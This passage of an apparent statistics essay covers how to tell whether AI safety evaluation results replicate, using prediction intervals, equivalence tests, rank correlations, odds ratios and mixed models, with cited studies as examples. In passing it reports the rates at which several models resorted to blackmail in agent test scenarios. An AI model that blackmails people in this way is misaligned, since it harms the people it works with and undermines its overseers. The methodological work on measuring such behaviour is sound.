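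The blackmail port has this problem. GPT-4.1's original rate was 80% in 100 runs, so ten new runs should give a rate between about 54% and 100%. The port's rate was 60%, which passes. Of the four models, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 fails, because its rate of 30% is below the lower limit of about 34%. A single failure is weaker evidence of a faulty port when a team checks several models. Even if the port were perfect and the models' results were independent, at least one of the four would fall outside its 95% interval about 19% of the time.

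In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the two rates differ by at least some margin, and they must show that they don't. In an ordinary test, they start by assuming that the rates are equal. The usual way to test equivalence is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For model B, the difference is 8 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 13.9, so the team can't claim equivalence with a margin of 10 points.

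The team has to fix the margin before it sees the results, based on how large a difference would change its conclusions. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) compared a small model with GPT-4o on 500 questions testing whether answers stick to a supplied document. GPT-4o led by 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −2.5 to 4.1, so the models were equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. The researchers justified the 5-point margin partly by how much scores on this benchmark had varied, including a 4.5-point change in GPT-4o's own score between two of their runs. Basing the margin on this variation, rather than on the decision at hand, makes it easier to declare two models equivalent when the scores are noisier.

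Laboratories that measure the same sample, such as contaminated water, often compare results with a z-score, described in the international standard ISO 13528:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the assessment

A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action, and anything in between is a warning. The standard deviation used to calculate it usually reflects how much competent laboratories differ or how much accuracy the work requires. The three AI safety institutes' scores on SQuAD 2.0 had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, though three deliberately different set-ups are a poor basis for a general figure. If the standard deviation is assumed to be 5 points and the assigned value is 22%, model B's z-score is (30 − 22) / 5 = 1.6, which is acceptable. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would be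 4, which calls for action. Most safety results come from only one party, so a team will rarely have a good estimate of the standard deviation.

The right-hand column shows what happens if the rates stay the same but each comes from only 50 requests (11 and 15 harmful answers):

| Standard | Question it answers | 300 requests each | 50 requests each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap of 95% intervals | No clear question | Match | Match |
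| 95% prediction interval | Could chance alone explain the gap? | 15.4% to 28.6%: mismatch | 5.8% to 38.2%: match |
| Equivalence test, 10-point margin | Is the true gap smaller than 10 points? | 2.1 to 13.9 points: not shown | −6.4 to 22.4 points: not shown |
| z-score, assumed deviation of 5 points | Is the result unusual among laboratories? | 1.6: acceptable | 1.6: acceptable |

With 50 requests, the difference between the two rates is no longer significant, although the rates are no closer. The studies are too small to show whether the rates differ. If "no significant difference" counted as agreement, a team could turn most mismatches into agreements by running fewer items. With an equivalence test, running fewer items makes agreement harder to establish. At rates near 50%, two studies need more than 540 items each to pass with a 5-point margin, even if their measured rates are identical.

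In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether the type of safety training predicted how often 15 models changed their answers under different serving conditions. The group averages differed by only 0.28 points, well within a 3-point margin, and the p-value was 0.942. Because the sample of models was small, Kadadekar reported no detectable association and was careful not to claim equivalence.

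In very large studies, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter for most purposes. If two tests with 5,000 items each found rates of 22% and 24%, the difference would be significant, but its 90% confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The rates would therefore still be equivalent within a margin of 5 points, which would usually matter more than the significant difference.

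Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, object to reducing such comparisons to success or failure, since nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. They recommend reporting the probability that an effect lies in a range that matters in practice. Their full method models the studies jointly, but a simple calculation can give this kind of probability here. Assuming all gaps were equally likely beforehand, there is about a 71% chance that the two pipelines' true rates for model B are within 10 points of each other, and a 20% chance that they are within 5. These figures are more informative than "match" or "mismatch", and readers with a different tolerance can calculate their own.

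I would use two of the standards to check a new safety test: a prediction interval to find gaps that need explaining, and an equivalence test before claiming agreement. If the result passes the first but fails the second, as with 50 requests each, the check is inconclusive.

### A high correlation can hide a large gap

When there are several models, researchers often report the correlation between the old and new rates. Medical researchers used to do the same when they compared a new measuring device with an established one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued that using correlation this way is misleading. If a new test added exactly 20 points to every model's rate, the correlation between the old and new rates would be a perfect 1, but none of the new rates would match the old ones.

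They proposed working with the differences between the two methods' results instead. A researcher calculates their average, which shows whether one method tends to give higher results than the other, and their standard deviation. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The two ends of this range are called the limits of agreement.

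In the blackmail port, the original and new rates have a correlation of 0.95, but the new rates are on average 19 points lower. The differences have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which puts the limits of agreement at roughly −43 and +5. Four models are too few for reliable limits, and with ten runs per model, much of the spread could be chance. The average difference is more informative. Chance would typically move it by about 6 points, so a 19-point drop is hard to explain by chance, even though three of the four models individually passed the prediction interval check.

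The correlation is high mainly because the original rates range from 15% to 96%. Almost any test that detects blackmail at all would distinguish models whose rates differ that much. Among models with rates between 15% and 25%, errors of the same size could eliminate the correlation.

Differences in percentage points are also hard to compare when some rates are close to 0% or 100%, because a rate near either limit can't move much further toward it. This is one reason to compare rates on the odds scale.

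### Noise beyond the choice of items

A model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens by sending 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices in an answer) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once.

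Part of this variation comes from pooling the temperatures. When only the seed varied, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The judge added noise too. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for 9 of these requests. The judge ran at its default temperature, so setting it to 0 might have reduced the noise.

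Unstable answers change a study's overall rate less than these figures might suggest, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose a quarter of the 876 requests were coin flips between refusal and compliance, and the rest never changed. This is worse than what Larsen found, since most unstable requests leaned clearly one way. Two runs with the same settings would still typically differ by only about 1.2 percentage points, or 3.5 points on a test with 100 requests. When two studies use different requests and ask each one once, the standard error already includes this noise, so adding it again would count it twice. The noise matters most when a team compares the studies request by request, or runs identical items and expects identical rates.

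Instability also depends on the subject of the request. In Larsen's closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. So two tests of the same size on different subjects can differ a good deal in how well their results repeat.

Batching has a much smaller effect. Companies usually process several requests together to save money, which slightly changes the order of the calculations and occasionally changes an answer. In Kadadekar's first experiment, on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels. But a reviewer who read 63 candidate cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate of changed labels ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Even if every change in the most affected model had gone in the same direction, its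 rate would have moved by less than 2.4 points, so batching is unlikely to explain a gap of 5 points or more.

Related items can be a bigger problem than any of these, because the standard formula assumes that each item provides separate information. Suppose a test's 300 requests are ten rewordings each of 30 basic requests. If a model that accepts one wording usually accepts the others, the test provides much less information than 300 unrelated requests would. The correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 requests provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. Model B's standard error in the earlier report would rise from 2.4 points to 5.6. Repeated runs of one agent scenario are an extreme case. A hundred runs can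 give a precise blackmail rate for that scenario but almost no information about how much the rate would change in another.

Many papers publish rates without error bars. If a paper gives the number of items and a simple pooled rate, the team can calculate the standard error itself. This is harder for averages over categories. In the earlier invented test with 90 fraud requests and 10 weapons requests, the average of the two category rates was 35%. Applying the simple formula to 35% and 100 items gives a standard error of 4.8 points, but the correct figure is 7.9 because half of the average depends on ten requests. If the paper doesn't report the number of items in each category, the team can't calculate the standard error and should ask for it. Abbas and colleagues warn that when leaderboards leave out uncertainty, readers take every small gap for a real difference.

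### What a match on 100 questions can show

Before their main comparison, Yaron and colleagues ran several well-known models on the first 100 questions of FACTS Grounding, the document-based benchmark they used. It has 1,719 questions, half of them private, and three judge models score the answers. GPT-4o scored 78%, against 78.7% to 79.2% on the official leaderboard, and GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3%, against 68.4%. They called this close match "strong evidence" that the first 100 questions were representative, but added that running the full dataset would be more convincing.

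A score of 78% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.1 points and a 95% interval from roughly 69% to 85%. Even with representative questions, a gap of 1.2 points or less would occur only about a quarter of the time, so the close match was partly luck. The check would also probably have missed a moderate problem. If the first 100 questions had been 5 points easier than the whole set, GPT-4o's score would still have fallen within the range expected from chance about four times in five.

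Scores from such a small sample can be unstable. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.3% after 50 questions and 67.3% after 100, so it scored about 77% on the second 50. If Yaron and colleagues had stopped at 50, they would have found a mismatch of 11 points.

The match also disappeared after Yaron and colleagues replaced two of the three judges with newer models. GPT-4o's score on the first 100 questions fell to about 74% (their tables give 73.5% and 74.0%). The new judges are the more likely cause, perhaps along with some randomness in the answers. Yaron and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions may also have lowered the score, but the questions were the same both times. On 500 questions with the new judges, GPT-4o scored 73.5%.

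With 100 questions, a score of 73.5% would still count as a match, since the prediction interval around the leaderboard's 78.7% runs from about 70% to 87%. With 500 questions, the interval is about 75% to 83%, so the same score fails, and the larger sample could detect a change that the smaller one would have missed. The earlier match therefore can't be used to confirm the absolute scores. The main comparison between GPT-4o and the small model isn't undermined, because both answered the same 500 questions and had the same judges.

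The first 100 questions could rule out a large fault, such as a broken prompt that lowered GPT-4o's score by 15 points or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference from the leaderboard, Yaron and colleagues would have needed about 540 questions, preferably drawn at random.

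## What does it show when models come out in the same order?

The port of the blackmail test gave rates 19 points lower on average, but it ranked all four models in their original order. Many researchers would consider the matching order good enough, since there is little reason to expect a new test with different requests to reproduce the exact rates. How much a matching order proves depends on how many models the team ran and how far apart their true rates are.

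### Measuring agreement in order

In this invented example, two studies each sent 100 requests to five models. Rank 1 is the safest.

| Model (invented) | Earlier rate | Earlier rank | New rate | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 5% | 1 | 14% | 2 |
| Q | 12% | 2 | 9% | 1 |
| R | 30% | 3 | 35% | 3 |
| S | 52% | 4 | 58% | 5 |
| T | 61% | 5 | 55% | 4 |

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. Five models form ten pairs. P and Q changed places, as did S and T, and the other eight pairs kept their order. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, so here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that when there are no ties, tau is twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs agree, and a tau of zero means that half do.

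Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moved:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models

Four models moved one place each, so the squared moves sum to 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If P had dropped from first to third and S and T had kept their places, tau would still be 0.6, but rho would fall to 0.7 because squaring weights large moves more heavily.

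In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of capability benchmarks and found that ordinary correlations between scores were about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau. The same result can therefore be reported as 0.6 using Kendall's tau or 0.8 using an ordinary correlation. Some researchers nevertheless apply the same cutoff, such as 0.8, to both.

### How often unrelated tests agree

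Three models can come out in six different orders, so two unrelated tests will put them in the same order one time in six. For four models the chance is 1 in 24, and for five it is 1 in 120. A perfect match on three models therefore can't meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, which the blackmail port's match on four models narrowly meets.

An imperfect match is weaker evidence. With five models, the rankings from two unrelated tests would reach a tau of 0.6 or more by chance about 12% of the time. With ten models, they would reach a tau of just over 0.5 only about 2.5% of the time.

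Small panels can also suggest relationships that don't exist. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures on seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Perlitz and colleagues found that tau between the same two capability benchmarks could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the models included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range available.

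### Models that are far apart

The 1-in-6 and 1-in-24 figures compare the new test with one that measures nothing relevant. That is an easy standard to meet, since even a badly flawed test can distinguish a model that refuses nearly everything from one that refuses almost nothing.

Gautam and colleagues tested this kind of contrast by comparing ordinary models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores safer than a random run of the altered copy. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 with their more reliable judges. They also tried Petri, an Anthropic tool designed to discover problems, and at least one of its 38 default scores separated the models with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of the other scores failed the researchers' checks, so the test can reject a measure. But two tools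 with different designs both passed, so passing reveals little about which one measures safety more accurately.

Suppose a sound new test would reproduce the order of three widely separated models 95% of the time, and a flawed test that still responds to safety training would do so 85% of the time (both figures are invented). The sound test is then nearly six times as likely as an unrelated test to produce a perfect match, but only 1.1 times as likely as the flawed one, so a match gives the team almost no help in telling a sound test from a flawed one.

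The check is harder to pass when the models are close together. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on models drawn from the whole range, and almost never agreed on the top three. They suggest reporting agreement separately for groups of neighbouring models. Someone choosing among the safest few models can't rely on a high correlation that comes mostly from including much less safe ones.

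### Near-ties

If the models' true rates are very close, however, sound studies will sometimes rank them differently by chance. Suppose two models have true harmful-compliance rates of 30% and 35%, and a study sends 200 requests to each. The difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the true 5-point gap is 1.07 standard errors. Such a study will put the models in the wrong order about 14% of the time.

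Two such studies disagree if exactly one of them gets the order wrong. The chance of that is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. It is about 42% with 50 requests per model and about 3% with 800. These figures assume that the models' results are independent. Reversals are rarer if both models receive the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones.

Two studies of closely spaced models therefore shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly on their order. If five models had true rates of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, two flawless studies with 200 requests per model would reach an average tau of only about 0.77. With 800 requests per model, it would be about 0.97. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this ceiling on tau from real data by repeatedly drawing two random subsets of a test, ranking the models on each and calculating tau between the rankings. A team with item-level results can do the same and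 compare its tau with the ceiling instead of with 1. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for software that learns from tables, shows mathematically that once two benchmarks are large, their remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

A simple remedy is to treat near-ties as ties. The team counts a pair of models as tied in a study if the gap between them is no more than 1.96 standard errors of the difference. In the five-model example, P and Q are tied in both studies, and so are S and T. These two pairs produced the reversals that lowered tau to 0.6, but their gaps were too small for either study to detect. The other eight pairs are clearly separated in both studies and keep their order.

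The version of tau called tau-b allows for ties. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives the formula:

tau-b = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √((all pairs − pairs tied in study 1) × (all pairs − pairs tied in study 2))

For the example, this is 8 / √(8 × 8) = 1.

The team should also report how many pairs it could separate. With similar rates but only ten requests per model, six of the ten pairs in the example would be tied, and "no reversals" would apply only to the other four. Listing pairs is better than sorting models into tied groups, because A may be tied with B and B with C even when A and C are clearly different. A reversal is strong evidence of a problem only if both studies separate the pair, in opposite directions. Li and colleagues counted every reversal, however small the gap, so their flip rates can't show how many would meet this standard.

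### What the order leaves out

Like an ordinary correlation, tau and rho stay at 1 if every model's rate is 20 points higher on a new test. In the invented example at the start, the rates for models A, B and C would rise from 5%, 22% and 61% to 25%, 42% and 81%.

Model A would still be the safest choice, but it would no longer meet a regulator's 10% limit. The ratios between models also change, since model B's rate was more than four times model A's in the old test and is less than twice as high in the new one. The two sets of results can't safely be combined in one ranking either. A model that appears only in the new test, with a rate of 35%, would look less safe than model B, which had a rate of 22% in the old test, even though the added model's rate in the old test would have been 15%.

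Judges can produce such shifts. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents do research, had two judge models assess 9,874 matched checklist items. One passed 82% and the other 88%, and in most of their disagreements the second judge passed an item that the first had failed. The two judges' rankings of the models still had a correlation of 0.96, the same as for two lists of seven that differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair.

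Models may also come out in the same order despite serious grading errors. Gautam and colleagues rejected rank correlation as a way to choose judges because a judge can keep the models in order while marking severe failures as minor. Their smallest judge gave a "low" or "pass" label to 44% of the cases that a frontier judge had rated "critical" or "high". The figure was around 10% for a medium-sized judge and for a large one.

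### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In the classic case, from image recognition, models kept their order while their scores shifted. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, for years the field's standard benchmark. They collected new photographs from the same website and a similar period, followed the original labelling procedure, and tested a decade's worth of models on the 10,000 images they selected.

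Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The top model went from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped to third place. The new leader had been fourth with 82.5% and also scored 72.2%, so the change at the top was between near-ties. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is above 1, so better models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test. Recht and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers had not tuned their models to the old test, because such tuning should have made later models lose more.

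Recht and colleagues showed with a simple model how a harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images has an average μ and a spread σ. Accuracy is then Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)), where Φ converts its input into a probability. A more skilled classifier always scores higher, however difficult the images are. For example, if all images are equally difficult (σ = 0) and μ rises from 0 to 0.5, a classifier with a skill of 1.5 falls from 93% to 84%, and one with a skill of 0.5 falls from 69% to 50%. They offered this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The model also assumes that a single skill determines performance on every item, which is less plausible for a safety test that mixes fraud, weapons and self-harm.

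Small changes in how Recht and colleagues selected the images had large effects on accuracy. In one version of their test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original, but it was 2.1 points higher when they used only the images that people had most often confirmed as correctly labelled. The straight-line pattern appeared in both versions, so it doesn't show which was closer to the original in difficulty.

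In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to the matching procedure. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people per image whether it showed the labelled object, then chose new images with a similar share of yes answers. But the new candidates were probably of lower quality on average than ImageNet's already filtered images, so a high share was more often due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people per image, the average share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A safety team that uses a few people's severity ratings to match new requests to old ones could make the same mistake.

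### Similar cybersecurity tasks, different orders

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement in order when they audited cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They ran ten models on eight benchmarks containing 23 tasks. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ask models to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and to name the group behind an attack. The tau-b between the two benchmarks' rankings of the ten models was only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Models moved by up to five places between the two severity rankings.

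These correlations are low enough that two unrelated rankings of ten models would produce one at least as strong, positive or negative, more than a quarter of the time. Berriche and colleagues warn against reading much into small values with so few models. The severity figure of 0.29 may also overstate the disagreement. Their printed scores for the original versions of the two tasks give a tau-b of about 0.58 when both scales run in the same direction, so 0.29 may come from another version of the scores. The attribution scores do show weak agreement, with a tau-b of 0.13 or 0.20 depending on whether CTI-Bench gives credit for naming a related group.

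Berriche and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to different scoring rules. Llama 3.3 came third on attribution in CTI-Bench and last in AthenaBench, where it scored 0%. When they ran AthenaBench in a common pipeline, Llama 3.3 scored 18%, so the zero probably came from the original pipeline. Chance must also have contributed, because CTI-Bench's attribution task has only 50 questions, so each answer is worth 2 percentage points.

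The same audit found that one factor explained 95.25% of the variance in scores across all 23 tasks. This is compatible with the weak agreement in order, because the factor mostly reflects that all the models find the same tasks hard. In the common pipeline, for example, every model scored below 9% on one task in CTI-Bench and above 80% on one in RedSage-Bench. Berriche and colleagues interpret the factor as a general difference between stronger and weaker models, but their table has a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns before the analysis. This would have removed the differences between the models' average scores.

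A shared factor of this kind is compatible with any ranking. For example, three models might score 91%, 90% and 89% on an easy task, and 9%, 10% and 11% on a hard one (these figures are also invented). The difference in difficulty explains nearly all the variance in the scores, yet the two tasks rank the models in opposite orders.

Even if the factor did measure the models' strength, both findings could hold. The 4.75% of the variance that the factor leaves unexplained is about as much as one of the 23 equally weighted tasks contributes, and it could be concentrated in a few tasks that rank the models differently. Variance also depends mainly on large gaps between scores, while tau counts a swap between two nearly tied models as much as any other swap.

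When Berriche and colleagues reran the benchmarks in the common pipeline, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Rank correlations between the original and new results ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Many of the original faults had affected only some of the models. In the original run of one benchmark, Gemma 4 usually copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of answering, and its score rose from 4% to 95% in the common pipeline. ImageNet's harder photographs, by contrast, lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

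Comparing orders is therefore better at catching faults that affect some models than faults that affect all of them. If a model moves several places in the order and the gaps are too large to be due to chance, the team should read that model's transcripts first. If no model moves, the team should still compare the sizes of the rates, because a fault that raised or lowered all of them would leave the order unchanged.

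## What counts as consistency when rates differ by tens of points between tasks?

Most of the comparisons so far use a single rate for each model on each test. But most safety tests combine several tasks, and a model may comply with 5% of requests on one subject and 90% on another. When rates differ far more between tasks than between models, both averages and correlations can be misleading.

### How the mix of tasks changes a rate

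In this invented example, two models have different rates of harmful answers on two tasks. The last two columns show their overall rates on two tests that mix the tasks differently.

| Model (invented) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Half task 1, half task 2 | 20% task 1, 80% task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Y | 15% | 70% | 42.5% | 59% |

Model X scores 35% on the equal mix and 50% on the second mix, even though its behavior is the same. If one study tested Y on the equal mix and another tested X on the second, readers would compare Y's 42.5% with X's 50% and conclude that Y was safer, although Y is worse on both tasks.

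Re-weighting both studies to a common mix of tasks solves this problem. The team multiplies each task's rate by that task's share of the common mix and adds up the results. With equal shares, X scores 35% and Y scores 42.5%, so X is safer, as it is on any other mix. Epidemiologists use the same method to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

To re-weight an old result, the team needs its rate on each task. If the earlier paper gives only an overall rate and the number of items per task, the team can still re-weight its own results to the old mix. It has to leave out tasks that only one study included, which it can't do if the old paper reports only the total. Re-weighting also makes the result noisier if it gives a large weight to a task with few items.

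### Agreement within each task

Large differences between tasks can also produce a high correlation between two studies that disagree about every model. Here the new pipeline reverses the order of three models on every task:

| Model (invented) | Task 1, old → new | Task 2, old → new | Task 3, old → new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 5% → 15% | 45% → 55% | 85% → 95% |
| L | 10% → 10% | 50% → 50% | 90% → 90% |
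| M | 15% → 5% | 55% → 45% | 95% → 85% |

If the team pools all nine pairs of rates, the correlation between old and new is 0.97 and the rank correlation is 0.80, but within each task both are −1. The pooled figures are high because task 3 comes out much more dangerous than task 1 in both pipelines, as it would in almost any two pipelines.

A single correlation across all combinations of model and task therefore mostly measures whether the two studies agree about the tasks. To test whether the studies agree about the models, researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each task, or subtract each task's average from its rates before pooling. In this example, subtracting the averages gives the correct correlation of −1.

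### Comparing odds instead of points

A 10-point increase is proportionally larger when the starting rate is low. Going from 5% to 15% triples the amount of harmful behaviour, while going from 50% to 60% increases it by a fifth. One way to put such changes on a common scale is to use odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p).

A rise from 10% to 20% has an odds ratio of 2.25, because the odds go from 0.11 to 0.25. A rise from 50% to about 69% has the same odds ratio, because the odds go from 1 to 2.25. A rise from 50% to 60% has an odds ratio of only 1.5.

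Odds are a good scale for measuring the effects of many pipeline changes because a change such as a more permissive prompt will mostly affect borderline requests, not those that a model almost always refuses or accepts. If a new prompt tripled the odds of compliance on every task, a rate of 2% would rise to 6%, 50% to 75%, and 95% to 98%. The same effect on the odds would appear as increases of 4, 25, and 3 percentage points.

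In the blackmail port, Claude Opus 4's rate fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1's by 20, but both models' odds fell by a factor of 2.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7's odds fell by a factor of 4.3. If the port had cut every model's odds to a third, the four rates would have been about 89%, 57%, 38% and 6%. The actual rates were 90%, 60%, 30% and 0%, and chance could easily produce differences that small with ten runs per model. A single change, such as a stricter judge or a slightly different prompt, could explain all four drops, but with so few runs, many other explanations would fit too.

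Some faults change the odds by a larger factor on some tasks than on others. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers raises a true rate of 1% to about 6%, an odds ratio of more than 6, but raises a true rate of 50% only to 52.5%, an odds ratio of 1.1. If the odds ratios between the old and new results are large only on the tasks with the lowest rates, the team should check for false alarms.

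Odds ratios from small samples are also very uncertain. If one model gives 10 harmful answers out of 100 and another gives 20 out of 100, the odds ratio is 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5. Two studies of this size can easily find ratios of 2 and 4 for the same pair of models.

When a rate is 0% or 100%, the odds ratio can't be calculated. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count, but this adds no information. Rates of 0% and 100% also hide real differences between models. A model that complies once in 100 requests has about ten times the odds of one that complies once in 1,000, but on a test with 50 requests, both will score zero more often than not. If two studies both find 0% for every model, their rates agree, but the results don't show whether the studies would rank the models in the same order.

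### Separating models from tasks

A mixed model is a statistical equation (not an AI system) for analysing all the answers at once on the odds scale. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, recommends mixed models for benchmark results. It uses them to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the results of 22 AI models on three capability benchmarks.

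A single percentage can stand for either of two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample, so two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A port that reuses the old questions should be compared on benchmark accuracy, and a new test with its own questions on generalized accuracy.

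Mixed models also divide the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Tasks with equal averages can differ in both. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic puzzles, scores varied less from question to question, but the models answered each question less consistently.

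To check a safety test with several tasks, the team also needs a term for each combination of model and task:

log odds of a harmful answer = overall level + model + task + model-by-task + item

The model term shows whether a model is more harmful in general, and the task term shows whether a task draws more harmful answers from every model. The model-by-task term covers differences the other two don't explain, such as a model being unusually compliant about fraud but not about weapons. In the first invented example, Y's odds are 1.6 times X's on both tasks, so the model-by-task effect is practically zero, even though the gap is 5 points on one task and 10 on the other. If Y's rate on task 2 had been 50%, Y would have been worse than X on one task and better on the other. The model-by-task effect would then have been large, and neither model would have been safer in general.

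Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use terms like these to work out how far a ranking of models would carry over to new tests. In simplified form, their measure of reliability is:

reliability = model variance / (model variance + model-by-benchmark variance / number of benchmarks + other noise)

Adding benchmarks reduces both the model-by-benchmark part of the noise and the rest, whereas adding items to the same benchmark reduces only the rest. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine AI agent benchmarks would raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. These were capability benchmarks, so there was some reason to expect that scores on them depended on a common ability.

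Mixed models can also handle unequal numbers of items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework built at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates rates for many subjects together and pulls those with little data towards the others. This makes estimates more stable when a subject has fewer than 20 results. But if the team checks against earlier results by adding a term for the difference between the old and new pipelines on each task, the method will pull those differences towards their average when data are scarce. This can make the pipelines look more consistent than they are, so the team should report the raw rates as well.

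### Six models on four safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest test of whether safety results carry over between benchmarks. Gringras ran six models on 2,617 items from four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), a set of opinion questions that test sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench that mostly tests needless refusal. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 62,808 records. Gringras analysed 60,112 of them after exclusions. The rates are for safe answers, so higher is better.

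With direct questions, the average rates were 90.8% on BBQ, 83.5% on TruthfulQA, 74.5% on XSTest and OR-Bench, and 33.8% on sycophancy. Two of the three scaffolds changed the pooled rate by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits each question into parts, has the model answer the parts separately, and combines the answers.

That figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, but raised it by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. TruthfulQA and BBQ supplied most of the items. If the four benchmarks were weighted equally, the drop would be only about 5 points. On sycophancy, the average changed by 0.4 points because large effects on individual models cancelled out. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

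Part of the drop came from a change in the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left the answer options out of the parts it sent to the model. When Gringras put the options back for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four of the five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

Gringras then tested the effect of the answer format separately, with 220 items that five models answered both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions:

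| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points | 2.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points | 1.5 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points | 7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points | 0.5 |

BBQ has the smallest difference in points but by far the largest odds ratio in our calculations from the published rates, because unsafe answers fell from 34 out of 600 to 5. That ratio of 7 is very rough because it depends on so few unsafe answers. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the differences could come from the scoring as well as the format.

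The format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57.1%, and Opus 4.6 led the open-ended version with 75.0%. On BBQ, the best and worst models were 6.7 points apart in the multiple-choice version and 2.5 points apart, or three answers out of 120, in the open-ended version.

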